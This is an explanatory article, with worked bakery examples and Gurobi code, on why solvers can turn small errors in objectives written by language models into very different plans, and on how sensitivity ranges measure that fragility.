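# Why optimisers amplify small errors in objectives extracted by language models

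## How does a request in words become a problem a solver can optimise?

Mathematical optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best choice among many permitted ones, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes or the most profitable use of a factory. A program called a solver takes a problem in precise mathematical form and searches for the best plan. Putting the problem into that form is a separate skill. Specialists in operations research, which applies mathematics to such decisions, can spend weeks on it, and many organisations have no such specialists. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this work. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, the language model writes the mathematics and the code, and the solver finds the plan.

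A solver optimises whatever objective it is given. The *true objective* is what the user wants maximised or minimised, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. The *extracted objective* is what the language model writes and passes to the solver. When the two differ slightly, the solver's plan can be very different from the one the user needed and much worse, but it can also be just as good or exactly the same. Most of the explanation lies in the mathematics of optimal plans, and a small example can introduce the necessary terms.

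### One request, from words to plan

A baker might ask, "I have one oven, free ten hours a day, and sixteen hours of staff time. A batch of bread takes an hour in the oven and an hour of work. A batch of cakes takes an hour in the oven and two hours of work. How should I divide the oven time to make the most money?"

The language model first has to settle what the baker controls. These quantities are the *decision variables*: here *b*, the batches of bread per day, and *c*, the batches of cakes. A plan is one value for each. Next comes the *objective*, the quantity to make as large as possible, which in this case is daily profit. The request gives no profit per batch, so suppose for now that the language model fills in the right figures, £40 for bread and £60 for cakes. The *constraints* are the limits a plan must respect, and the *data* are the numbers in all of this. Everything together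 is the *formulation*:

- maximise 40*b* + 60*c*
- subject to *b* + *c* ≤ 10 (oven hours)
- *b* + 2*c* ≤ 16 (staff hours)
- *b* ≥ 0, *c* ≥ 0

The language model then writes the same thing as code for a particular solver. For Gurobi, a widely used commercial one, a few lines of Python suffice:

```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

m = gp.Model("bakery")
b = m.addVar(name="bread", lb=0)
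c = m.addVar(name="cakes", lb=0)
m.setObjective(40*b + 60*c, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
m.addConstr(b + c <= 10)
m.addConstr(b + 2*c <= 16)
m.optimize()
```

The solver reports the status "optimal", a profit of £520, and the plan: four batches of bread and six of cakes.

Every problem of this kind has the form "maximise *f*(*x*) over all *x* in *X*", where *x* is a whole plan, *f* is the objective, and *X* is the *feasible set*, meaning all plans that satisfy the written constraints. Minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative, so this form covers minimisation too.

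The bakery problem is a *linear program*, because its objective and constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. An *integer program* also requires some or all variables to be whole numbers. This difference can matter even in tiny problems. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a golf course that must carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart holds four people, a pull cart holds one, and at most 60% of the carts may be golf carts. The answer is 29 carts. Without the whole-number condition, the minimum would be about 28.6, which isn't a usable number of carts.

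Several groups now build pipelines that perform these steps. At Microsoft Research, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*OptiMind*, 2025) trained a language model to turn a complete description of a problem into Python code that builds the problem, calls a solver and prints the answer. The model has 20 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a company's own machines. Microsoft released it as a public preview in January 2026 (ishai, *OptiMind*, 2026). Gurobi also has an assistant, Gurobot.

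Other systems add more steps around the same core. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that interviews the user, asks for data tables, and then writes a script to compute whatever the formulation needs and the tables lack, such as distances between towns when the user has only coordinates. It then writes the code, runs a solver and produces a report in plain English. Xie includes the interview because, according to the paper, business users rarely describe a whole problem at once and tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

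### Numbers and rules that the user never stated

The baker's missing profit figures are an example of this. A language model that meets such a gap can ask the user or guess, and a reasonable guess produces code that runs. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) measured how often guessing leads to the correct answer. They took complete problems from seven public collections, replaced the numbers that most affected the solution with phrases such as "a certain rate", and had GPT-5.3-Codex write the formulation. When the system asked the user no questions, it reached the correct optimal value in between 5.6% and 34.2% of problems, depending on the collection. When it could ask, and a simulated user always replied with the exact figure, the range rose to between 27.0% and 87.6%. This was a deliberately severe test because the researchers hid the numbers they had found to matter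 most, so the results don't estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

Requests can omit rules as well as numbers. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) withheld 178 facts from a set of 100 requests, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point or whether a factory may deliver late. They then counted how often a language model treated a withheld fact as settled without asking about it. In the version of the test where models asked multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 made 0.66 of these assumptions per run, and Opus 4.8, the best of the four models, made 0.46.

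When goals conflict, the language model often has to supply a number that the user could not have stated if asked. The usual method is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each goal by a number expressing its importance and optimises the total. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted, though the weights typically need manual or repeated tuning.

Suppose the baker adds, "and I'd hate my regulars to find the bread gone." The language model has to decide how much bread the regulars need, say six batches, and whether that is a firm rule or a preference. If it is a preference, the model also has to set a penalty of *w* pounds for every batch short of six, and the baker's sentence doesn't show whether *w* should be 15 or 25. The objective becomes 40*b* + 60*c* − *ws*, where *s* is the shortfall. Swapping a batch of cakes for a batch of bread reduces profit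 by £20, so the plan stays at four batches of bread and six of cakes if *w* is below 20, and changes to six of bread and four of cakes if *w* is above 20.

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, show the same gap with a school principal. Each of ten San Francisco schools must be assigned one of three start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. The goals are to spread students across the slots and to disturb current hours as little as possible. In one version, the principal says that the first goal should have "twice the weight" of the second, and the translation is nearly mechanical. In the other, the principal gives no weights and talks about keeping transport manageable and about worries at the school over an earlier start. Across nearly 3,500 simulated conversations, the system reached the stakeholder's best timetable 65% of the time when the two could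 talk at length and 17% of the time after a single exchange, even though the stakeholder tried to share everything at the outset. Language models played the stakeholders and answered according to fixed scoring rules, so each stakeholder had a definite preference. Real principals' preferences may be less definite.

Invented numbers can just as easily end up in the constraints. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trip planner in which the language model converts a traveller's stated tastes into scores, perhaps 5 points for a museum and 1 for a market, and these scores form the objective. The model also estimates how long each visit will last, and those estimates count against the traveller's time limit. Travel times come from a map service, and the user sets the limit. The solver therefore combines measured quantities with guessed ones and treats them all alike.

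### What the solver guarantees

When an exact solver returns "optimal" for a linear or integer program, it has proved, up to a small numerical tolerance, that no plan satisfying the written constraints scores better on the written objective. It can also return "infeasible", meaning that no plan satisfies all the constraints, or "unbounded", meaning that the objective can improve without limit.

These reports describe only the formulation. The solver never receives the baker's request, so it cannot check whether the formulation matches it. If the language model had typed 600 instead of 60, the solver would have found the best plan for a bakery whose cakes earn £600 a batch, and proved it optimal.

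Any difference in meaning between the formulation and the user's problem is an *extraction error*. Some stop the code or make the problem unsolvable, so somebody notices. With a *silent error*, the solver can still solve the problem and report the solution as optimal. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these semantic errors and point out that they are harder to find and repair than ordinary bugs because running the code doesn't reveal the mismatch.

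A *heuristic* looks for a good plan without proving that it is the best, which is often the only practical option when a problem is very large or has an awkward shape. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, are heuristics that repeatedly vary and recombine the better plans found so far. Some pipelines choose the method automatically. *COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sends linear and integer problems to a mathematical-programming solver, and uses an evolutionary solver when the program can evaluate the objective but not express it as a convenient formula.

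An exact solver that runs out of time can still give a partial guarantee. It may have found a plan worth £500 and proved that no plan is worth more than £520. The plan then falls short of the best possible value by at most £20, a bound called the *optimality gap*. Both figures refer to the extracted objective, so even a plan with a gap of zero may be unusable for the baker.

### Movement, decision loss and disappointment

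People who say that an optimiser "got it wrong" may mean any of several things. To distinguish them, let *f* be the true objective and *g* the extracted one. Let *x*\* be the best plan under *f*, and *y* the plan the solver returns.

*Movement* is the distance between *y* and *x*\*, or how different the plan looks. *Decision loss*, also called regret, is *f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*y*), the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the plan chosen. *Disappointment* is *g*(*y*) − *f*(*y*), the value the solver predicted for its plan minus the plan's true value. These definitions assume that the user can carry out *y*. A plan that breaks a real constraint has no straightforward true value until somebody specifies what happens when it fails.

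The bakery's best plan, with true profits of £40 and £60, is worth £520. The table shows three mistakes a language model might make in writing those profits and the plan each one leads to. Movement is the total number of batches that change.

| Mistake in the extracted objective | Plan (bread, cakes) | Predicted profit | True profit | Movement | Decision loss | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
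| Both profits 25% too high (£50 and £75) | 4, 6 | £650 | £520 | 0 | £0 | £130 |
| Bread at £25 instead of £40 | 0, 8 | £480 | £480 | 6 | £40 | £0 |
| Bread at £65 instead of £40 | 10, 0 | £650 | £400 | 12 | £120 | £250 |

If both profits are inflated in proportion, the forecast is badly wrong, but the baker loses nothing because the ranking of the plans has not changed. Undervaluing bread is harder to detect. The solver drops bread altogether, so the wrong figure never enters the predicted profit, and the day's takings match the forecast. A baker who compared the two would find no error, while losing £40 a day. A plan can also change a lot without reducing profit. If cakes truly earned £80 a batch, four batches of bread with six of cakes would earn £640, the same as eight batches of cakes alone, so the baker would have no reason to prefer either plan.

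Li and colleagues report a case in which disappointment and decision loss differ widely. Five workers, each faster at some jobs than at others, must take one station each on an assembly line, and the line can run no faster than its slowest station. The language model's first formulation maximised the sum of the five workers' rates, which gives 28 pieces a minute. The correct answer is 5. Li and colleagues rightly call the 28 meaningless, and their system repaired the objective on a later attempt. But according to their table of rates, the workers in the assignment that produces the 28 run at 5, 5, 6, 5 and 7 pieces a minute, so the line runs at 5. No assignment can do better, because no worker exceeds 5 at the first station. The wrong objective therefore still produced an optimal plan, with a disappointment of 23 pieces a minute and a decision loss of zero. Anyone who compared only the reported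 values would have marked it as a failure. The reverse can also happen. Sadeghi and colleagues caution that different numbers in a formulation can yield the same optimal value, so a matching value does not establish that the solver has found the plan the user wanted.

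## What mistakes do language models make when they write the problem?

An extraction error can damage the objective, the constraints, the decision variables or the data. For *OptArgus* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues worked with operations research specialists to list 83 types of such errors, which they call optimisation-modelling hallucinations. Of these, 18 are in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the step from mathematics to code. A formulation that looks different from the reference answer but means the same thing doesn't count as an error.

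### Errors in the objective

The most basic mistake is to optimise in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues give the example of a region that must buy enough electricity at the lowest cost. If the formulation maximises cost instead, the solver picks the most expensive generators first. The plan still meets demand and every other written limit, so it can look like an ordinary purchasing plan. In the bakery example, the same mistake would be obvious because the solver would recommend baking nothing. A model can also give a single term the wrong sign. If it subtracts a warehouse's penalty for running out of stock from the cost being minimised, every shortage lowers the total, and the best-scoring plans have more shortages.

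A coefficient is often wrong because the language model has put a correct number in the wrong place. Suppose a delivery firm pays a fixed cost for each van it uses, but the formulation charges that cost for each leg of the van's route. The fixed cost of a van that drives twelve legs is then counted twelve times. Mistakes with units also produce wrong coefficients. The cost of electricity is the price per kilowatt-hour times the power times the hours, so a formulation that leaves out the hours in a schedule of quarter-hour slots overstates the bill fourfold. If electricity is the only cost, the plan doesn't change, just as the baker's plan didn't change when both profits were inflated in proportion. But if the objective also contains a penalty for late work, the solver may delay jobs that were worth running on time.

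Weights go wrong in the same way. A factory that wants to reduce both cost and carbon emissions might get an objective that adds the two with a weight of 1 each. With cost in euros and emissions in tonnes, these seemingly neutral weights equate a tonne of carbon with one euro, so emissions have almost no effect on the plan. Measuring emissions in kilograms would make them count a thousand times as much.

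The objective can also lack a term. If a workforce plan includes wages and hiring costs but not the cost of layoffs, layoffs count as free, so the solver's plan may repeatedly lay off and rehire people as demand changes. The formulation may also optimise a related quantity instead of the right one. For example, a refrigerated-delivery firm may want its longest route to be as short as possible, to protect the cargo, while the formulation minimises total distance. Suppose two vans can drive either 50 kilometres each, or 20 and 70 kilometres. The solver picks the second plan because it totals 90 kilometres instead of 100, even though its longest route is 20 kilometres longer.

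Language models sometimes turn a preference into a rule. In Li and colleagues' example, a manufacturer wants to fill its orders first and then balance the work across production lines as far as possible. A formulation that requires exactly equal workloads may leave orders unfilled or have no feasible plan. If the bakery would prefer not to run out of bread and the formulation requires at least six batches, the requirement costs £40 of profit a day, however mild the preference was. The opposite error, turning a rule into a preference, is more dangerous. If a chemical tank must never fall below a safety level and the formulation only penalises low levels, the solver will let the tank fall below the safety level whenever that saves more than the penalty.

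### Errors in constraints, variables and data

A language model can get a constraint wrong by a single word, for example by requiring at least one captain on each flight when the airline needs exactly one. If every captain assigned to a flight costs money, the cheapest plan uses one anyway. But the error can change the plan when something else favours a second captain, such as a rule that every captain must fly a minimum number of hours. A model can also keep a rule's numbers but leave out one of its conditions. If a machine repair must run for five consecutive days, a constraint that only fixes the total at five lets the solver scatter those days across a month.

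Missing constraints often concern facts too obvious to mention. In a monthly production plan, the stock at the end of a month equals the stock at the start plus production minus sales. Without that equation, nothing connects stock to production, and the solver can use goods that nobody made.

Language models often struggle to choose between whole-number and continuous variables, according to *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The wrong type changes which values a decision may take. For example, a warehouse is either open or closed, so its variable should be 0 or 1. If the formulation also allows the values in between, the plan may open 0.4 of a warehouse.

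Data errors arise when the language model has to find or work out a number. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by moving the numbers of existing textbook-style problems into separate tables. In some versions, the model had to calculate a figure from others. For example, a profit of $5 per product might be replaced by a selling price of $15 and a production cost of $10. A formulation that enters 15 as the profit has the wrong data. In other versions, the model had to forecast a figure from past values. Some models copied the value from the second-to-last period, while others forecast correctly but did not use the result in the formulation.

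### How often each kind occurs

*COOPA*, by Li and colleagues, reports an early breakdown of modelling errors from the team that trained ORLM, a language model specifically for optimisation modelling. In a sample of these errors, 56.3% were incomplete formulations, 30.3% were faulty translations of an objective or constraint, and 13.4% were misunderstandings of the text. The code passed about 95% of the time. These categories don't always show which part of the formulation was wrong, since an incomplete formulation may lack a constraint, a variable or part of the objective.

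In *OptArgus* (May 2026), Li and colleagues gave 484 problems to 13 language models, and specialists examined all 6,292 outputs. About a third contained an error. Variable errors appeared in roughly 18% of outputs, code errors in 11%, constraint errors in 9% and objective errors in 1.5%. A single output could contain several errors. The code figure is high largely because one small model, Qwen3-4b, produced 397 of the 675 code errors. Without that model, the rate is about 5%.

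The table gives the results for five of the models. The last column covers only outputs that reached the correct optimal value.

| Model | Objective | Variables | Constraints | Code | Any error | Errors despite correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.4% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.8% | 39.3% | 3.9% | 12.2% | 46.5% | 24.5% |
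| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 1.2% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 7.2% | 18.8% | 33.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% | 31.1% |

Across all 13 models, about one in eight outputs with the correct value still contained an error. SIRL, which was trained with rewards based on solver results, matched the correct value more often than any other model, at 90.3%, but only 71.9% of its outputs were fully correct. Training for the final value may leave errors that don't change it, although ORLM, which learned from worked examples instead, had an even larger share of hidden errors.

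The low rate of objective errors doesn't mean that language models reliably find out what users want. The specialists kept only problems with unambiguous descriptions. When they later tried to insert each of the 83 error types into correct solutions, they found no suitable place in any of the 484 problems for 8 of the 18 types that concern the objective. Requests like the baker's, with missing figures and competing wishes, give a model many more chances to get the objective wrong.

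Li and colleagues also left the strongest commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, out of the panel because these would have made too few errors on such easy problems. They warn that both can still fail on harder ones, and results for other strong models suggest the same. The *COOPA* system's best average, achieved with GPT-5.2, was 70.6% correct answers across three collections. Li and colleagues don't divide the remaining failures by type, and errors in the collections themselves may account for some of them.

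*NLData2Opt* shows that language models make more mistakes when the text doesn't contain every number they need. Liu and colleagues tested ten language models and three other methods, all writing formulations in AMPL, a specialised modelling language. When the text contained every number, 51% of the formulations compiled and 23% reached the exact optimal value. When some of the numbers had to be calculated, 42% compiled and 8% reached the exact value. The figures were 37% and 7% with one number to forecast, and 41% and 8% with several. Among formulations that compiled, the share with the right value fell from about 45% to about 19% when numbers had to be calculated or forecast.

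The fall in scores is more informative than the scores themselves. Several models scored zero on many of the tests, and on one collection GPT-4o-mini did far better than the larger GPT-4o, which suggests that trouble with the required format caused part of the failures. In the forecasting tasks, a forecast that is slightly off usually changes the optimal value slightly and so counts as a miss. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the exact figure in only 53% of the tasks with one unknown, but its forecasts scored 0.96 out of 1 for closeness. Near misses of this kind don't explain the errors in calculated numbers, which have an exact answer. Even with partial credit for values near the correct one, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, fell there from between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the collection, to between 0.50 and 0.61. None of these counts by error type or data source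 covers the frontier models released since the summer of 2026.

### Why running the code leaves silent errors

Many pipelines run the code and return any error message to the language model, which then tries again. This works well for mistakes that stop the program, because the model has something specific to repair. In *NLData2Opt*, the common ones were syntax errors (such as missing semicolons), references to quantities the formulation never defined, and data for parameters that didn't exist.

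If a model writes a bread profit of £25 instead of £40, the software gives no error message. It checks whether the formulation follows the rules of the modelling language and whether its parts fit together, and a wrong profit passes both checks. Repeated attempts therefore remove the errors that stop the code but leave the silent ones. They can even increase the number of silent errors that reach the user, because a program that used to crash may also contain a wrong constraint, which reaches the user once the program runs. In the *OptArgus* panel, DeepSeek-v3.2 made no code errors, yet almost one in five of its outputs was wrong.

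Some coding mistakes don't stop the program. Li and colleagues list cases in which the code omits a constraint that appears in the mathematics, or runs correctly but reports the wrong number.

The solver gives more useful feedback when a problem is infeasible. It can identify a small set of conflicting constraints, where removing any one resolves the conflict, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the baker wants at least six batches of bread and four of cakes, and the language model writes five for the cakes. The eleven batches would then exceed the ten oven hours. Correcting the five to four gives a workable plan worth £480. Deleting the oven limit also makes the problem feasible, but the solver then reports an optimal profit of £540 for a plan that needs more oven hours than the baker has. *ORLoopBench*, a benchmark of 5,362 faulty formulations for language models to repair,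 found that when models rewrote the whole program, the new version could likewise be feasible but solve the wrong problem.

Finding silent errors requires comparing the formulation with the request. Li and colleagues built a detector called OptArgus, in which separate language model agents examine the objective, variables, constraints and code. They compared it with a single prompt that used the same list of error types and the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The detector raised no alarm on 85% of correct formulations, compared with 48% for the single prompt. But when the researchers inserted one known error, the detector's first answer named the exact type only 40% of the time, even though it had the list of error types.

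### Small in wording and small in mathematics

People might call an extraction error small because the text of the formulation is almost right. For the solver, an error in the objective is small if the extracted objective gives every feasible plan nearly the same value as the true objective. An error in a constraint is small if it moves a limit only slightly. The bakery example shows that an error can be small in one sense and large in the other.

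| Change to the bakery formulation | Change in wording | Change in mathematics | Solver's plan (bread, cakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread at £39 instead of £40 | One figure | No plan's value changes by more than £10 | 4, 6 |
| Bread at £400 instead of £40 | One extra zero | A plan's value can change by £3,600 | 10, 0 |
| "Minimise" instead of "maximise" | One word | The ranking of all plans reverses | 0, 0 |
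| No limit on staff hours | One missing line | The limit rises from 16 hours to infinity | 0, 10 (needs 20 staff hours) |
| Profits in pence instead of pounds | Every profit figure | Only the unit changes | 4, 6 |

The baker stated the staff limit in five words, "sixteen hours of staff time", but leaving it out has the same effect as assuming unlimited staff. Leaving out a cost is the same as setting it to zero, so the error is as large as the cost. Rounding, a slightly inaccurate forecast or a weight that is a little too high are numerically small errors. Reversed directions and substituted objectives are usually larger errors, even when they differ from the correct version by a single word. A wrong variable type can cause a small error or a large one. The golf course's answer moved only from 29 carts to 28.6, but 0.4 of a warehouse may have no sensible whole-number equivalent.

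Measures of how wrong a formulation is can mix these meanings. In the MIND study, Liu and colleagues examined 100 incorrect outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that, on average, a third of the variables, constraints and objectives in each were wrong, as judged by another language model. They conclude that errors tend to stay in one part of a formulation. That is useful for repair, because much of the formulation may be worth keeping. But the measure counts a missing staff limit the same as a slightly wrong one.

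Their training method also gives partial credit when a formulation's optimal value is close to the correct one, on the assumption that better formulations produce closer values on average. The credit is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two values to the larger value. Of the bakery mistakes described earlier, undervaluing bread at £25 costs the baker £40 a day but would earn a credit of 0.92, more than the 0.80 for overstating both profits by 25%, which costs the baker nothing.

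## Why can a small coefficient error change the whole solution?

A linear program usually permits infinitely many plans. The baker with ten oven hours and sixteen staff hours could make 3.7 batches of bread and 2.2 of cakes, or any other mixture within those limits. But the solver only needs to compare the corners of the feasible set, and a small change in the objective can make the best plan jump from one corner to another, skipping the plans between them.

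### Why the best plan is at a corner

A corner, or *vertex*, is a feasible plan that doesn't lie between two other feasible plans. A constraint is *active* at a plan that meets it with no slack. Four batches of bread and six of cakes use all the oven hours and all the staff hours, so both limits are active at that plan. Carleton University's *Extreme points* proves that if a linear program has an optimum and its feasible set has at least one vertex, then some vertex is optimal.

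1. Among the optimal plans, take one with as many active constraints as possible. If only one plan makes all of those constraints active, it is a vertex. (If it lay between two feasible plans, the same constraints would be active at both of them too.)
2. Otherwise the plan can move along some straight line, forwards or backwards, while those constraints stay active. The other constraints have slack, so a small step either way is feasible.
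3. The objective must stay constant along this line. If a step forwards raised it, the plan would not have been optimal. If a step forwards lowered it, a step backwards would raise it.
4. Keep moving until another constraint becomes active. This must happen in at least one direction, because a feasible set with a vertex cannot contain an endless straight line. (Such a line would run parallel to the boundary of every constraint, so a plan could also move both ways from the vertex.) The new plan is equally good and has more active constraints, which contradicts step 1.

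A problem meets the condition about vertices if its variables cannot be negative and it has a feasible plan. The number of vertices is also finite, because each is the only plan at which a particular group of constraints is active. In the bakery problem, the boundaries of the four constraints cross at six points. Two of these break a limit, and the other four are the vertices: no baking (£0), ten batches of bread (£400), eight of cakes (£480), and four of bread with six of cakes (£520).

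On a graph with bread along the bottom and cakes up the side, these vertices are the corners of a four-sided shape. Plans that earn the same profit lie on a straight line, and higher profits correspond to parallel lines further out. The best plan lies on the outermost line that still touches the shape. That line touches the shape at one corner, unless it runs along an edge, in which case every plan on that edge ties. Changing a profit figure tilts the lines. A small tilt usually leaves the same corner best, but once the lines tilt past the slope of an edge at that corner, the best plan moves to the other end of that edge.

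### A 4% error that moves every oven hour

Suppose the baker now has 100 oven hours a week and no other limit. An hour of bread truly earns £10 and an hour of cakes £9.80. The best plan is baking only bread, which earns £1,000, while baking only cakes would earn £980. The language model extracts the right value for bread but writes £10.20 for cakes, about 4% too much. The solver compares £1,000 for bread with £1,020 for cakes and gives all 100 hours to cakes.

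| Extracted value of a cake hour | Hours of bread | Hours of cakes | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9.00 | 100 | 0 | £1,000 |
| £9.80 (correct) | 100 | 0 | £1,000 |
| £9.99 | 100 | 0 | £1,000 |
| £10.00 | any split | any split | £1,000 |
| £10.01 | 0 | 100 | £1,001 |
| £10.20 | 0 | 100 | £1,020 |
| £15.00 | 0 | 100 | £1,500 |

An error of 19p leaves the plan unchanged, but an error of 21p reassigns every hour, and a larger overestimate changes the plan no further. The predicted profit, by contrast, never jumps. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for linear programs in general. The optimal value changes continuously with the objective's coefficients, but the plan that achieves it can jump.

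They also prove that the jumps disappear if one looks at all the plans within some small tolerance of the best. For example, bakery plans that use every hour and come within £5 of the maximum can include up to 25 hours of cakes with cakes at £9.80, up to 50 at £9.90, and any split from £9.95. Istace and colleagues argue that the difference between optimal and nearly optimal plans is often negligible in practice, because data and solvers are imprecise. That is a fair point about the plans' value, but a solver normally returns a single plan from this range, and that plan can still jump.

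### How large an error a plan can absorb

The *normal cone* of a vertex is the set of objectives for which that vertex is optimal, with each objective written as a list of its coefficients. The cone contains exactly the lists that can be made by multiplying each active constraint's coefficients by any non-negative number and adding the results. Denkowska, Denkowski and Kornafel (2018) give an elementary proof of this in *Linear programming on non-compact polytopes and the Kuratowski convergence*.

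In the original bakery problem, the oven limit has coefficients (1, 1) and the staff limit has (1, 2). The true profits, (40, 60), are 20 times the first plus 20 times the second, so they lie in the cone of the plan with four batches of bread and six of cakes. No plan can earn more than this plan's £520, because any plan's profit equals £20 for each oven hour it uses plus £20 for each staff hour, which is at most 20 × 10 + 20 × 16 = £520. If the language model extracts bread's profit as £25 instead of £40, the multipliers become −10 and 35. Because one is negative, the extracted objective lies outside the cone, and the solver chooses a different corner.

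When the feasible set is bounded, the cones of its vertices fill the whole space of possible objectives and overlap only at their boundaries. An error in the objective therefore changes the plan only if it moves the objective across a boundary, so average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the plan is right. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. One statistical model fits the cost data much better than another but misplaces the point where the two routes cost the same, so it recommends the wrong route over a wide range of conditions. The worse-fitting model gets that point about right and chooses well.

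The distance to the boundary depends on how much better the best vertex is than its rivals. With *f* as the true objective and *g* as the extracted one, as before, let *h* = *g* − *f* be the error. The best plan *x*\* stays optimal as long as, for every other vertex *v*,

*h*(*v*) − *h*(*x*\*) ≤ *f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*v*).

The right-hand side is the true margin of *x*\* over *v*, and the left-hand side is the advantage that the error gives to *v*. With 100 oven hours, the all-bread plan has a true margin of £20 over the all-cakes plan. An error of 40p an hour adds £40 to the all-cakes plan and puts it ahead, whereas an error of 10p adds only £10 and leaves the all-bread plan ahead.

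If every coefficient may be wrong by up to *δ*, the error can favour a rival by at most *δ* times the movement between the two plans. The best plan is safe when *δ* is smaller than the margin divided by the movement for every rival. In the original bakery problem, eight batches of cakes trail the best plan by £40 and differ from it by six batches in total, so they can overtake it only if the errors exceed £6.67 a batch. Ten batches of bread trail by £120 and differ by twelve batches, so the errors would have to exceed £10 a batch. In the problem with 100 oven hours, the margin is £20 and the movement is 200 hours (100 fewer of bread and 100 more of cakes), so the plan can withstand an error of only 10p on each coefficient. A plan is most fragile when a rival is almost as good but very different. The next-best vertex is usually the first to overtake as errors grow, but one with a larger margin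 can overtake sooner if it differs more from the best plan.

### The ranges a solver reports

Many solvers report, for each coefficient, how far it can change before the current solution stops being optimal. Gurobi stores the lower end in an attribute that Gurobi's *SAObjLow* describes and the upper end in a matching one. Two more lines print them for the original bakery problem:

```python
for v in m.getVars():
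    print(v.VarName, v.SAObjLow, v.SAObjUp)
```

The best plan stays the same if the bread coefficient alone varies between £30 and £60, or if the cake coefficient alone varies between £40 and £80. In the original bakery problem, the mistaken bread values of £25 and £65 both changed the plan because they fell outside the bread range.

Such ranges are useful when a coefficient is a guess. In the textbook example *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant must add vegetables to its dishes to meet rules on vitamins and fibre. The cheapest mixture contains 290 grams of pickled cucumber per dish and a little carrot and cabbage. The cucumbers come from an old stockpile, and their price of €0.15 a kilogram is only an accounting figure. If the other prices stay the same, this mixture remains the cheapest for any cucumber price between about €0.03 and €0.25. Above €0.25, the cheapest mixture contains no cucumber.

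But the solver calculates the reported range from the extracted coefficient, because it has no access to the true one. With 100 oven hours and cakes at £10.20, the range for cakes starts at £10, so the baker can see that a small correction would change the plan. If the language model had misplaced a decimal point and written £98, the range would still start at £10, and the plan would look very safe although it would be just as wrong. *Decision making under uncertainty* (2000) challenges the common view that a wide range makes a plan reasonably safe.

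The ranges a solver reports can also be too narrow. Suppose the baker has tins for only six batches of cakes. The plan of four batches of bread and six of cakes then has three active constraints, although two are enough to define a vertex. Optimisers call such a vertex degenerate. The solver may identify it from the oven and staff limits alone and report a range of £30 to £60 for bread. But the plan stays optimal even if bread earns almost nothing, because the baker has no tins for more cakes. According to *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (Koltai and Tatay, 2011), most linear-programming software gives misleading sensitivity information in this situation.

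### When several coefficients are wrong together

Each reported range assumes that all the other coefficients are right. Suppose the language model writes £52 for bread and £50 for cakes in the original bakery problem. Both figures are within their ranges, but bread now appears to earn more per oven hour, so the solver switches to ten batches of bread. A coefficient can also leave its range without changing the plan if other coefficients change too. The University of Notre Dame's *Sensitivity analysis* works through a problem with three variables in which one coefficient, originally 4, can rise to 27 on its own before the plan changes. Raising it to 30 leaves the plan unchanged if the other two coefficients rise by 1 and 4.

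When *k* coefficients vary together, the safe region is a *k*-dimensional shape with flat sides, as Jensen and Bard explain in *Sensitivity Analysis*. The individual ranges only measure how far this shape extends along each axis. Because the shape has no dents, the plan is guaranteed to stay optimal if each change is divided by the largest change its own range allows in that direction and the resulting fractions add up to at most one. In the bakery, the bread coefficient rises by £12 out of an allowed £20 and the cake coefficient falls by £10 out of an allowed £20, so the total is 1.1 and this rule can't guarantee that the plan stays optimal.

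*The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* gives a single percentage by which all the coefficients can be wrong at once, in any combination, without changing the plan. For the original bakery problem, this tolerance is about 14%, although bread's coefficient alone could fall by 25% or rise by 50%. With 100 oven hours, the tolerance is only about 1%.

A language model may well get several coefficients wrong together, because one misreading can affect every number of the same kind. If the misreading affects the costs but not the penalties, or one product but not another, it can change which solution is optimal even though each coefficient looks acceptable by itself.

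### Whole-number plans and ties

Integer programs behave in much the same way. The feasible whole-number plans are separate points, and the smallest shape without dents that contains them all has whole-number plans at its corners. A linear objective always reaches its best value at one of these corners, so each corner has its own normal cone. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson, 2026) describes the same pattern for problems in which only some variables must be whole numbers, where the plan stays the same until the objective leaves a particular region. The paper defines a plan's stability radius as the size of the largest error that leaves the plan unchanged, whatever the error's direction.

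The jumps can be costly to carry out. Suppose a firm must open exactly one of two warehouses in different towns, which cost £500,000 and £503,000 a year. An error of more than £3,000 in favour of the more expensive site moves the whole operation to the other town. The solver also gives less warning of such jumps, because it normally has no exact description of the shape around the whole-number plans. Gurobi provides its coefficient ranges only for the corner solutions of linear programs.

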